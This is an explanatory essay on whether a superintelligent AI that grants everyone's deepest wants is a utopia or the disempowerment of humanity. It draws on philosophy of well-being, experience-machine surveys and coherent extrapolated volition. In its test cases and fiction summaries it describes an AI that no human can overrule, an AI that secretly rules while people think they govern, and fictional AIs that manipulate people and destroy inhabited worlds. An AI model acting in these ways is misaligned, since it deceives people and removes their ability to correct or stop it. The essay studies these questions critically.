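# If an AI Gave Everyone What They Most Deeply Want: Would It Be a Good Outcome or a Loss of Human Power?

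## The scenario and the question it raises

A full-satisfaction scenario is a hypothetical future in which an artificial intelligence reliably gives people what they most deeply want, for as long as they exist. Writers on the long-term future of AI disagree about whether to hope for it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would be content to let a godlike AI choose a direction "for itself and for humanity" once people had satisfied themselves that it shared their aims. Teslo regards much the same future as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, because people would live on in comfort but no longer steer their civilisation.

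AI companies began arguing publicly about this question in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that people should surrender their free will to AI. The rival company OpenAI published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*.

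### What the scenario assumes

The AI in the scenario is a superintelligence, meaning that it greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A superintelligence could have any aims, good or bad, so the scenario also has to assume that the AI is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its makers, or humanity, intend. Alignment can mean intent alignment, in which the AI follows instructions, or value alignment, in which it pursues what is good for people whether or not anyone has told it to. An intent-aligned AI carries out a foolish or cruel order that a value-aligned AI may refuse.

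This AI can do whatever intelligence and technology allow. It cures diseases, produces goods without human labour, and predicts what a person will turn out to have wanted. It aims to satisfy people's deepest wants rather than their requests. If someone orders another drink but wants far more to stay sober, the AI acts on the wish for sobriety. It does not break down, drift from its aims or lose its position to a rival, and a person born in a thousand years fares as well as one alive at the start. It serves everyone, including unpopular minorities and people who dislike machines, as far as logic allows. Not even a superintelligence can satisfy two people who each want to be the world's only ruler.

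Teslo reasonably doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. For the sake of argument, the scenario assumes that such an AI could be built and recognised. If something is still wrong with a future in which the AI never fails anyone, the reason must be something other than the risk of failure.

### Four test cases

The description so far leaves open who, if anyone, can overrule the AI, and what people believe about this. In the base case, no human can overrule, correct or remove the AI, and everyone knows it. Each of the other three cases changes only one feature of the base case.

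| Case | Who can overrule the AI | What people believe |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | No human | The truth |
| Removable case | People acting together | The truth |
| Owned case | A small group of people, who happen to want everyone well served | The truth |
| Deceived case | No human | Falsely, that they are in charge |

In the case where people can remove the AI, they may never use that power, and the AI may serve them forever without correction. But they still hold the power jointly, and no person or clique can use it alone.

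The owned case depends on luck, because the owners could order the AI to neglect or harm everyone else and just happen not to want to. Intent alignment is enough to make this case work, since the AI only has to follow its owners' instructions. In the base case, the AI takes orders from nobody, so the outcome depends entirely on its own aims.

In the deceived case, elections and parliaments might go on much as before. Voters and ministers would believe the results were their own doing, while the AI arranged what matters.

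The four cases are useful because daily life can look alike in all of them. Someone who objects to the base case but accepts the removable case must be objecting to the missing check on the AI, since that is the only difference. Anyone who finds the owned case worse than the base case must care about who rules, not just how well everyone lives.

Three of the cases resemble futures described in *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the book's twelve possible futures. In the "benevolent dictator" future, everybody knows that an AI runs society. It enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. This is close to the base case, except that the base case includes everyone, not just most people. The "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that humans confine and exploit, with good or bad results depending on who controls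 it. The owned case is the version in which the controllers mean well. The "protector god" corresponds to the deceived case. It maximises human happiness, intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. None of the twelve matches the removable case. Tegmark also describes a "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. This is not a full-satisfaction scenario, because those people are unsatisfied as well as powerless.

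### Three versions in fiction

The Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, is a space-faring civilisation of about thirty trillion people. Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* describes a society without laws or material scarcity. Its humans live for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain and release mood-altering drugs from their own glands, and work only as a kind of play. Extremely capable AIs called Minds run the starships and often also the Orbitals, the huge ring-shaped habitats where most people live. Nothing is compulsory, and people may leave, though they then lose access to the Culture's technology.

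It is hard to tell who is in charge in the Culture. Any citizen may propose a ballot on any issue, and everyone, human or machine, has one vote. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight the Culture's great war, and the minority declared itself neutral and split away. But machines usually carry out what the voters decide, with humans taking turns as liaison officers. The starships don't need humans to run them, and Banks puts the humans' standing aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, states outright that the Minds govern the worlds where Culture citizens live. Fetlińska observes in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* that the protagonists of the novel *Excession* are machines, and the critic David Pattie remarks that they play out the main plot over the humans' heads. The Culture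 therefore lies somewhere between the base case and the removable case. Its citizens control the Minds only if the Minds would comply with a vote against themselves, and whether such citizens count as free is disputed.

*Friendship Is Optimal*, by a writer using the name Iceman, is a much darker story based on the children's television series *My Little Pony*. According to TV Tropes, a fan-edited wiki about fiction, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and Hanna, an AI expert who heads the games studio, builds an AI version of the series' Princess Celestia. This AI has a single drive, "to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies", and must have people's consent. Those who consent are uploaded, meaning their minds are moved into a computer, to live in the pony land of Equestria.

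The AI does what it promised, but the result is still horrible. TV Tropes notes that it knows human psychology well enough to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to upload, however reluctant they were before. Civilisation slowly collapses around the people who refuse, and the AI strips the universe for resources, including inhabited planets. It also makes new minds as instruments for satisfying the existing ones, which *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a blog post named after the story, counts among the story's really horrifying implications. The post still calls humanity absurdly lucky, because most people in the story survive in recognisable form and have their values satisfied. Some readers had to learn from others that Iceman intended the story as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment.

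Much of the horror comes from two departures from the full-satisfaction scenario. The AI satisfies values only in one form it prescribes, so a person with no interest in ponies gets ponies anyway, and it gives people who hold out poor service or none. It also manipulates people, but an AI that met every condition of the scenario might still do that by shaping the circumstances in which people say yes to it.

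An AI that simply did as people asked might seem safer. *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a 1994 novel by Williams, imagines one that follows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not harm a human or allow harm through inaction, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Prime Intellect, a supercomputer, discovers how to alter reality. Taking the laws literally, it makes everyone immortal and, according to the publisher's description on LibraryThing, "provides instantly for every stated human desire".

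About six hundred years later Caroline, one of the oldest people alive, spends her time on a sport in which players die elaborately and painfully before Prime Intellect restores them. She can have anything she wants, as Williams puts it, "except the sense that her life has meaning". When she learns that Prime Intellect has also destroyed distant alien life as a possible threat to humans, she seeks out Lawrence, its maker, and finds that he has no real control over it. Williams remarks in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel's ideas, that Lawrence did not know about later research on AI goal systems. With Lawrence's help, Caroline forces the machine to undo everything it has done, and the two find themselves on an Earth with no other people.

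Caroline's misery is weaker evidence against the full-satisfaction scenario than it looks. Prime Intellect grants stated wishes, but she deeply wants a meaningful life, which she can't get by asking for it. An AI that served her deepest wants would have needed to notice this and arrange the world differently, if any arrangement could have helped. The ending also gives a reason to doubt that the power to remove an AI is always reassuring, because two people end an arrangement that covers all of humanity without asking anyone else. In the case where the AI is removable, people would make that decision together.

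### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Teslo's essay makes several complaints about "handover", the surrender of humanity's direction to an AI. She wonders how people would remain useful to one another, what democracy could mean in such a world, and where most of humanity would have given its consent. She also objects that we would no longer decide the direction of civilisation. These complaints raise different questions, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

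The complaint about usefulness concerns whether the scenario is good for the people in it, which depends on how well each person's life goes for that person. Even sympathetic writers see a difficulty here. Banks holds that people "hate to feel useless", and thinks his Culture humans would find mere enjoyment slightly empty without the good works their civilisation does elsewhere. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "solved world", in which people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, practical purposes no longer need human effort, and human nature itself has become malleable. The philosophical problem that remains is what gives life a point.

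Democracy and consent bear on whether the scenario is just or free. That depends on people's relationship to whoever or whatever rules them, and on how the ruler came to power. The scenario could be unjust or unfree even if every life went very well. In the owned case, for example, people live as well as they do in the base case, but a few humans could ruin them with an order.

Another question is whether the outcome makes good use of the whole future, which may be very long and may contain far more than the people the AI serves. A measure of how well those people are doing leaves out the aliens Prime Intellect destroys and the inhabited planets the pony AI consumes, yet these matter a great deal to whether those futures went well overall. So do the things a contented humanity might have done but never did, because a future can satisfy everyone in it and still fall far short of what was possible.

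All of these questions need a point of comparison. An employee of a big AI lab told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that it was still much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. He may well be right, and Teslo could agree without giving up any of her complaints, since a future can be far better than extinction and still be unfree. Choosing between the base case and the removable case is harder. People get what they most deeply want in both, so the choice depends on how much it is worth to be able to say no to the AI, even for people who would never do so.

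## Whether getting what you want makes your life go well

The simplest argument for calling the full-satisfaction scenario a utopia has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true.
2. The AI makes everyone's desires come true.
3. So everyone's life goes as well as it can.

The scenario assumes the second premise, at least as far as logic allows. The first premise is a claim about well-being, and philosophers have argued over claims of this kind since Plato. If it is false, people could get everything they want and their lives could still go badly.

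The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains the term as how well a life is going for the person who lives it. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. The argument's conclusion is only about well-being, so calling the outcome a utopia also requires welfarism, the view that only well-being has value.

### Three theories of well-being

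Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its length and intensity. On that measure, an oyster that felt only faint pleasure would have a better life than a person who flourished for eighty years, if the oyster lived long enough. Some people accept this result, but many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid the problem by arguing that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are by nature more valuable than others.

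For a hedonist, the base case is good if it is pleasant, and the deceived case is as good if it feels the same. The deceived case might even be better, since people could find it depressing to know that a machine rules them.

The desire-satisfaction theory is the first premise of the argument. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes its simplest form, which holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. Most supporters add that stronger desires count for more. Heathwood notes that it is hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things she will never take any interest in. Economists like the theory for a more practical reason, since they can observe what people choose but can't directly measure their pleasure.

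On this theory, the base case is good for people almost by definition. Whether the deceived case is good for them depends on what they want. A voter who wants to help govern her country, and wrongly believes she does, has an unfulfilled desire. If that desire is one of her deepest, the AI has not given her everything she most deeply wants. Someone in the base case who deeply wants humans to rule also has an unfulfilled desire, but she knows it is unfulfilled.

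Objective-list theorists think that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The list often includes knowledge and friendship, and some philosophers add autonomy, which means living by one's own informed and considered choices. On this view, the base case is good for people only as far as it contains the things on the list. If knowledge is on the list, the deceived case is worse than the base case, because people are wrong about something as basic as who runs their world. Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that things people don't want are good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a theory could be elitist and true, and that an objective-list theorist can oppose forcing the good life on anyone.

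### Getting what you want and feeling satisfied

The word "satisfaction" is misleading here because it also names a feeling. Heathwood says that on the standard theory, a desire is fulfilled if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels anything. A mother who wants her estranged son to be happy gets what she wants if he is happy, even if she never finds out. If he is unhappy and a friend lies to her about it, she may feel satisfied, but her desire is unfulfilled.

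The blog post *Very different, very adequate outcomes* describes an AI that maximises a weighted mix of people's preferences and their pleasure. If all the weight is on pleasure, people are happy but the AI respects none of their preferences. If all the weight is on preferences, people might get everything they choose and still always be miserable, as in some forms of depression, where a person is miserable but unwilling to choose otherwise. According to the post, most of the mixtures in between are acceptable because they avoid both disasters.

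Most people want to feel good, which offers some protection against the miserable extreme. An AI that served their deepest wants would have to produce a great deal of happiness. But this protection depends on what people happen to want, and someone who cared little for happiness would not have it.

### Fulfilled desires that seem to do no good

Most objections to the desire-satisfaction theory describe someone who gets what they want but seems no better off. A supporter can amend the theory so that it no longer implies that the person benefits, or can accept that the person benefits and deny that this is absurd. Fletcher discusses both strategies in *Desire-fulfilment theory*.

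The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a highly addictive drug that gives users a very strong desire for another dose every morning. Taking it gives no pleasure, but going without causes quite severe suffering. The drug is free and will never run out. Suppose we measure how well a life goes by adding up its fulfilled desires, each weighted by strength, and subtracting the frustrated ones. If the craving has a strength of 10, fifty years of morning doses add more than 180,000 points. By this measure, the addict's life may be far better than it would have been without the drug, even though the drug only creates a desire and then satisfies it.

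The usual reply to Parfit's case is to ask which whole life the person most wants to lead, instead of adding up their fulfilled desires. Most people would rather not be addicts, even with a steady supply of the drug, so the drug doesn't make their lives better. An AI that only added up fulfilled desires would have a reason to get everyone addicted. The reply works well against Parfit's case, and it suits a scenario in which the AI serves people's deepest wants instead of every passing craving.

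But people's wishes about their whole lives can be badly informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to stay because he has no idea what either life would be like. He may well have been happier as a gardener. Many philosophers would count only his idealised desires, which are what he would want if he were better informed, clearer-headed and more reflective.

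In another of Parfit's cases, he meets a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, feels strong sympathy, and wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never finds out. His desire has come true, yet it is odd to say that this made his own life go better.

A desire theorist could count only desires about one's own life, which rules out the case of the stranger. But this also rules out much of what people care about most. A woman may deeply wish that humanity will govern itself long after her death. If wishes like this have no bearing on her well-being, the AI can disregard this one without making her life worse. The restriction therefore helps the argument for utopia by excluding a desire that the argument would otherwise have trouble accommodating.

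A theorist could instead require that people know their desires have come true. On this view, the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit because he never learns of it. But if events we never notice can't help us, it is hard to explain how an unnoticed deception can hurt us. The theory would then lose much of its reason for ranking the deceived case below the base case.

Pointless desires are harder to deal with. The philosopher John Rawls described a highly intelligent person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. She might not want this if she knew everything about her other options, but Heathwood sees no reason why full information must always remove such a desire. Some critics suspect that philosophers who expect this are quietly assuming that counting grass is not worth doing, which they can't assume under the desire-satisfaction theory.

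The alternative is to accept that the grass-counter's life is going well for her, even if others find it strange or ugly. This is easier to accept in a world run by a superintelligence. If a brilliant mathematician counts grass today, the rest of us lose her theorems, and that loss may explain some of our discomfort. If an AI could prove the same theorems, the only question left would be what is good for her. People still disagree about that, and I know of no argument likely to persuade someone who finds her life obviously empty.

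Some people want things that would harm them. The encyclopedia's example is a boy so angry at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that he wants to shoot himself to get back at her. Heathwood's milder example is someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing they have developed a severe allergy to it. Heathwood argues that eating the pie is good in itself, because the person gets something they want very much, but bad all things considered, because being ill will frustrate many of their other desires. The same reasoning applies to the boy, who would give up everything else he will ever want to satisfy one desire.

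This reply works only if the person has other desires that conflict with the harmful one. A man who feels extremely guilty might want above all for his life to go badly. If it goes badly, he gets what he most wants, so the theory implies that it is going well. But if it is going well, he isn't getting what he most wants. The theory gives no stable answer for him, and an AI trying to fulfil his deepest desire would have no consistent instruction to follow. Such people are probably very rare, but they are an exception to the claim that the AI can make everyone's life go well by fulfilling their desires.

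### The experience machine

The best-known thought experiment about well-being is an attack on hedonism. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to suppose that neuropsychologists could give them any experience they liked by stimulating their brains. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached, believing that they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. They could choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay out to look after others. In a 1989 version, Nozick makes the choice permanent and has friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines.

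Nozick argues roughly that if only how our lives feel from the inside matters, then life in the machine is at least as good as any other. But he thinks most of us would refuse to plug in for life, and would think we were right to refuse, so something else must matter too. He suggests that we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

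The desire-satisfaction theory seems to escape this objection. Someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't write one in the tank, so the desire is unfulfilled however good the experience feels. But Nozick did not offer the machine as support for that theory. He thought that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and he refused to make "getting whatever you desire" the standard. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) also questions the common view that the machine is a problem only for hedonists. If someone does want to spend life in the tank, the desire-satisfaction theory implies that the tank is good for that person, which many people find hard to accept.

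The base case differs from Nozick's experience machine because the AI gives people actual things instead of the experience of having them. They live in the real world and know who runs it. Their friends are real people who can like or dislike them, and a novelist has real readers. The complaint that nothing in their lives is real therefore does not apply.

Nozick's less famous "result machine" is much closer to the base case. It produces in the world any result that a person would have produced, so someone could use it to end a real famine. Nozick still found machines like this disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". A similar objection could apply to the base case, even though everything in it is real, depending on how much the AI leaves people to do for themselves.

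In the deceived case, as in the original machine, everyone is wrong about something important. Nozick describes a man whose children secretly detest him and whose admirers snicker behind his back, and says few of us would call his life wonderful. People in the deceived case are better off than he is, because their friends and families really love them. They are wrong only about who is in charge, which may matter a great deal to a politician but hardly at all to someone who never votes.

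The base case could also include experience machines. If a person's deepest want is to live in one, the AI will provide it. Surveys give some idea of how common this would be.

### What surveys of the machine have found

For decades philosophers assumed that almost everyone would refuse to plug into an experience machine, and would do so because they value reality. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the choice. Participants imagined being told that their brain had been connected to an experience machine by mistake, and that their life so far had been a computer program. They could stay connected and forget what they had been told, or go back to their real life.

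The participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with 24 in each version of the survey. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose to return to reality when they were told nothing about it. When told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent did, and when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, only 50 per cent did. In a follow-up, Mr. Smith warned participants that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 per cent stayed in the machine, according to Ross (2022) in *A Response to The Experience Machine*.

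De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013) illustrates the bias in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap, although far more should have preferred the other gift.

Nozick argues that the best explanation for why most people refuse the experience machine is that reality is valuable in itself. But if people also refuse to leave a machine they are already in, attachment to the life they know might explain both refusals. De Brigard concludes that people's reaction to Nozick's story is not evidence that they value being in touch with reality.

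That conclusion seems too strong. With 24 students in a group, the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. The reversed story also makes the machine the status quo, so the bias favours staying in it. Around half of the students still chose to give up everything they had ever known for a reality they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if reality meant nothing to them.

Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), which reports a survey of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Each student read only one story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (about 84 per cent) chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who chose reality gave reasons that ignored the story's terms, such as a worry that the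 machine might not work.

Another 77 students read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and the students had to pick what was best for him, ignoring his family and society. About 55 per cent chose the machine. Weijers concluded that a fairer version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

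Status quo bias explains only part of this change. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of slides, breaks the gap of about 40 percentage points between the two stories into three steps. Giving Boris a past divided between the two lives accounted for 12 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for another 12, and removing other distractions from Nozick's story for 16.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also points out that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one, so a student could value reality and still think that so much extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland gave 81 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, a revised story in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Of these, 73 said that he should choose the real life.

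The survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would want to give. Rowland did ask people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that Boris gave up nothing for reality, so anyone who thought there was even a small chance that reality matters would choose it. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that few people are convinced hedonists, but it doesn't show how much happiness people would give up for reality.

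People may refuse to enter a machine partly because they don't want to lose one another. Weijers's slides also report a survey of 140 American Mechanical Turk workers, in which 42 per cent said that they should accept a permanent place in a machine. In a separate group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be permanently out of contact, 68 per cent said that they should accept. The base case has an advantage here, because people get what they want without losing anyone.

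Training in philosophy does not seem to help much. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that expert philosophers are not immune to these biases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers in Löhr's study were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the story.

These surveys are about what is good for one person. Inglis studied views about a whole future, in work the encyclopedia also describes. Participants at a Chinese university imagined a world in which every sentient being was connected to a machine that gave constant, heroin-like pleasure but no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should try to achieve. The others may have had moral objections or imagined that it would be boring, so the result doesn't refute hedonism about well-being. But it suggests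 that very few people would call a future a utopia merely because everyone in it felt wonderful. The full-satisfaction scenario would look like this only if this was what people most deeply wanted, and most of Inglis's participants clearly didn't want it.

### How far each theory supports the argument

If hedonism is true, the first premise is false, although it may be a useful rule of thumb. People usually enjoy getting what they want, so the base case would probably contain a lot of pleasure. But some people most deeply want to finish a gruelling piece of work or live as a hermit, and an AI could make them happier by ignoring that desire. If it gave them what they wanted, their lives would go less well than they could, so the conclusion would not follow.

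The desire-satisfaction theory supports the argument best, but it still leaves a gap if well-being is the sum of a person's fulfilled desires. Suppose two people get everything they want, but one wants a great deal and the other very little. The person who wants little has a lower total, so their life could go better even though the AI has fulfilled all their desires. The gap closes if the best life for a person is the one they most want to lead as a whole. The AI can then give both people their best possible lives, and the argument works as long as we are willing to say the same of the monk and the grass-counter.

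The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a deeper objection to the theory back to Aristotle. We want to write a great novel because we think it would be good to do, not the other way around. If so, desires are at best a fallible guide to what is good for us. Heathwood replies that nearly everyone wants things like friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they seem good for everyone. If a strange person truly had no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they would do that person no good.

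This reply is persuasive about knowledge, but less so about friendship. I doubt that a contented person who has no friends and wants none is missing nothing. Someone who shares that doubt will probably prefer an objective list theory, on which the AI gives people good lives only if they want the right things. Since nearly everyone wants friends and some understanding of the world, most people in the base case would do well by this standard too. Autonomy is the difficult item on the list, because an AI that nobody can overrule might give people all the other goods but leave them without enough autonomy.

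Some philosophers combine the two theories, so that friendship or knowledge benefits people only if they also want or enjoy it. On this view, fulfilling a desire for something worthless does no good, so the AI would need some way of telling which desires were worth fulfilling.

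## Which desires should count

The AI in the full-satisfaction scenario gives people what they most deeply want, but one person's desires can conflict, and it is not obvious which is the deepest. Every Monday, a hypothetical gambler named Daniel says he wants to stop gambling and gives his bank card to his sister so that he can't spend his wages. But every Friday he says he wants to play, because he thinks a big win must be coming after so many losses. He then borrows cash from a colleague and loses it at roulette.

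The AI could pay for his chips, close the casino, remove his craving or leave him alone. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several accounts of what a person really wants, and the AI's choice would depend on which one it followed.

### What people say and what they choose

The simplest account is that people want what they say they want. Daniel then decides what counts as his desire, and the AI needs no theory about him. But he says different things on different days, and on Fridays he asks for chips because he wrongly thinks he is due a win. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Giving Daniel the chips is a similar mistake.

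Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose among the available options instead, an approach called revealed preference. By this theory, Daniel prefers to be without his card on Mondays and to gamble on Fridays, and an AI that followed it strictly would help him do both.

Reversals like his are common. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically choose the $110, but 30 days later, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, they sometimes take the $100. We can't tell from their choices which preference to respect.

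### Wanting to want something

In a 1971 paper on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to choose between conflicting desires. People have first-order desires, such as a desire to gamble, and second-order desires about those desires. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he acts against the will he wants to have. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it.

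Daniel is like the unwilling addict. He wants to gamble, but he also wants not to act on that desire. On Frankfurt's account, the AI should side with his Monday self. It would have no such reason to interfere with a cheerful gambler who lost just as much money. This fits the ordinary idea that some desires are more a person's own than others.

However, second-order desires can also be mistaken. Suppose Daniel played cards for pennies and was ashamed of it only because his parents had taught him that all games were sinful. He would want to be rid of a harmless pleasure, and it isn't clear that the AI would do him a favour by removing it. In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson objected more generally that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it needs some further source of authority over the first. If a third-order desire supplies it, the same question arises about that desire. Frankfurt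 answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. But people sometimes do this because they have been misinformed.

### Informed desires

Many philosophers count only idealised desires because of cases like the orphan monk, who has no idea what life as a gardener would be like. Richard Brandt developed one version of this view in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts at the right moments.

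For Daniel, the relevant facts include the odds. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, so a €100 bet on red loses about €2.70 on average. Forty such bets in an evening lose about €108 on average, and a run of losses doesn't change the odds on the next spin. If he pictured this clearly every Friday and no longer wanted to play, his desire was irrational by Brandt's test. But he might still want to play because he loves the room and the people in it. The test would then count his desire as rational, whatever his sister thought.

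Peter Railton revised this idea in 1986. He asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, which can differ from what the informed version would want for himself. An informed Daniel with no craving could easily walk past the casino, so he would have no reason to give away his own bank card. But he would want the actual Daniel to keep giving his away, because he would know that Daniel usually ends up gambling on Fridays when he has it.

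Informed desires also matter in the deceived case. Even a voter who has never cared who governs might want real elections if she knew that the AI ran the country.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's paper applies the same approach to all of humanity. He proposed that the first superintelligence should carry out our coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what we would collectively want under better conditions. He uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He called his definition of coherent extrapolated volition poetic, but each clause describes something the AI has to work out.

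| Clause | What the AI works out | Applied to the gambler |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | What people would decide if they had the facts | Daniel knows the odds |
| "thought faster" | What they would decide with more time and intelligence | He thinks through where his debts lead |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | What they would decide after changing the traits they want to change | His craving weakens, as he wishes it would |
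| "had grown up farther together" | How long contact with other people would change them | He has spent years with his sister and with former gamblers |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | How predictable the result is | If he might go either way, the AI leaves his options open |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | How strongly and clearly people's extrapolated wishes agree | His wish counts alongside everyone else's wishes about casinos |
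| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which desires people would want the calculation to include | He can want his Friday craving left out |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Whether people would want to rewrite or replace the procedure | He and others might prefer a different procedure, or none |

The third clause excludes many immoral desires. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his plan, so the plan is not part of his volition.

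The AI starts with a detailed model of each person's mind. It estimates what would happen if that person had new knowledge, a year to think, or fifty years to grow up. It then rates the result in three ways. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. Daniel would readily accept a correction about roulette odds, so that distance is short, but it would be long if a far wiser Daniel wanted something that the present Daniel found incomprehensible.

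The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's example, humanity in the distant future will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would justify stopping people now from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not filling their lives with cheesecake. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely instead of guessing.

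This differs slightly from the full-satisfaction scenario. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to be a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with a constitution, a different AI or something else. He also guessed that people would want the AI to give emergency help and set a few background rules, not to optimise every detail of their lives. If people's extrapolated wish were to keep the power to remove the AI, an AI following the procedure would give them that power, and the base case would become the removable case.

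The philosopher Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, doubts that even a superintelligence could do the calculation. For one person, it would have to catalogue his beliefs and desires, find the inconsistencies, model how he learns, simulate the social experiences that would make him wiser, resolve any new inconsistencies, and check whether the actual person would approve of the result. It would then have to do the same for eight billion others. Bostrom answers that the AI could make a good guess and improve it over time. Prinzing replies that a guess is not precise enough when so much is at stake, and that the AI would have no examples of extrapolated volitions to learn from. He would instead tell the AI to love everyone equally, since it could study real loving relationships. His worry about the difficulty of the calculation matters less in the full-satisfaction scenario, which assumes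 that the AI is capable enough. That assumption doesn't address his other worry, that extrapolated people would still disagree about politics and morality.

### Objections to idealised desires

David Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no such thing as a fully informed point of view. To compare two lives properly, an idealised person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has known great luxury can't know what a plain life is like for a person who has never known anything else. If the idealised person forgot each life before starting the next, he would eventually have to remember them all at once to compare them, and it is hard to see why his judgement would then be reliable. In 1995 Connie Rosati added that how people appreciate a life depends on their character, so no single character could appreciate every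 life equally well.

The objection is much weaker when people need only a little more information. Daniel can learn that no win is due without experiencing every possible life, and he already has some idea of life with and without gambling. But an AI that served people for as long as they existed would also have to choose among futures very different from anything they know, and for those choices there may be no best-informed version of Daniel to consult.

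People can also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they hear first. If Daniel first met a statistician, he might come to see gambling as an expensive hobby and set himself a budget. If he first met a priest, he might come to see it as a sin, and then reject the statistician's budget as an excuse to gamble. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that people are this changeable. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of the questions in a survey can change what people say about their values.

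Under Yudkowsky's procedure, this would count as spread, and the AI would leave Daniel's options open. That is reasonable if only a few questions depend on the order of reflection, but if most important questions do, the AI will have very little to act on. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different, equally stable results, and he didn't mind as long as each was a good place to live. But judging which places are good requires a standard that the procedure doesn't supply.

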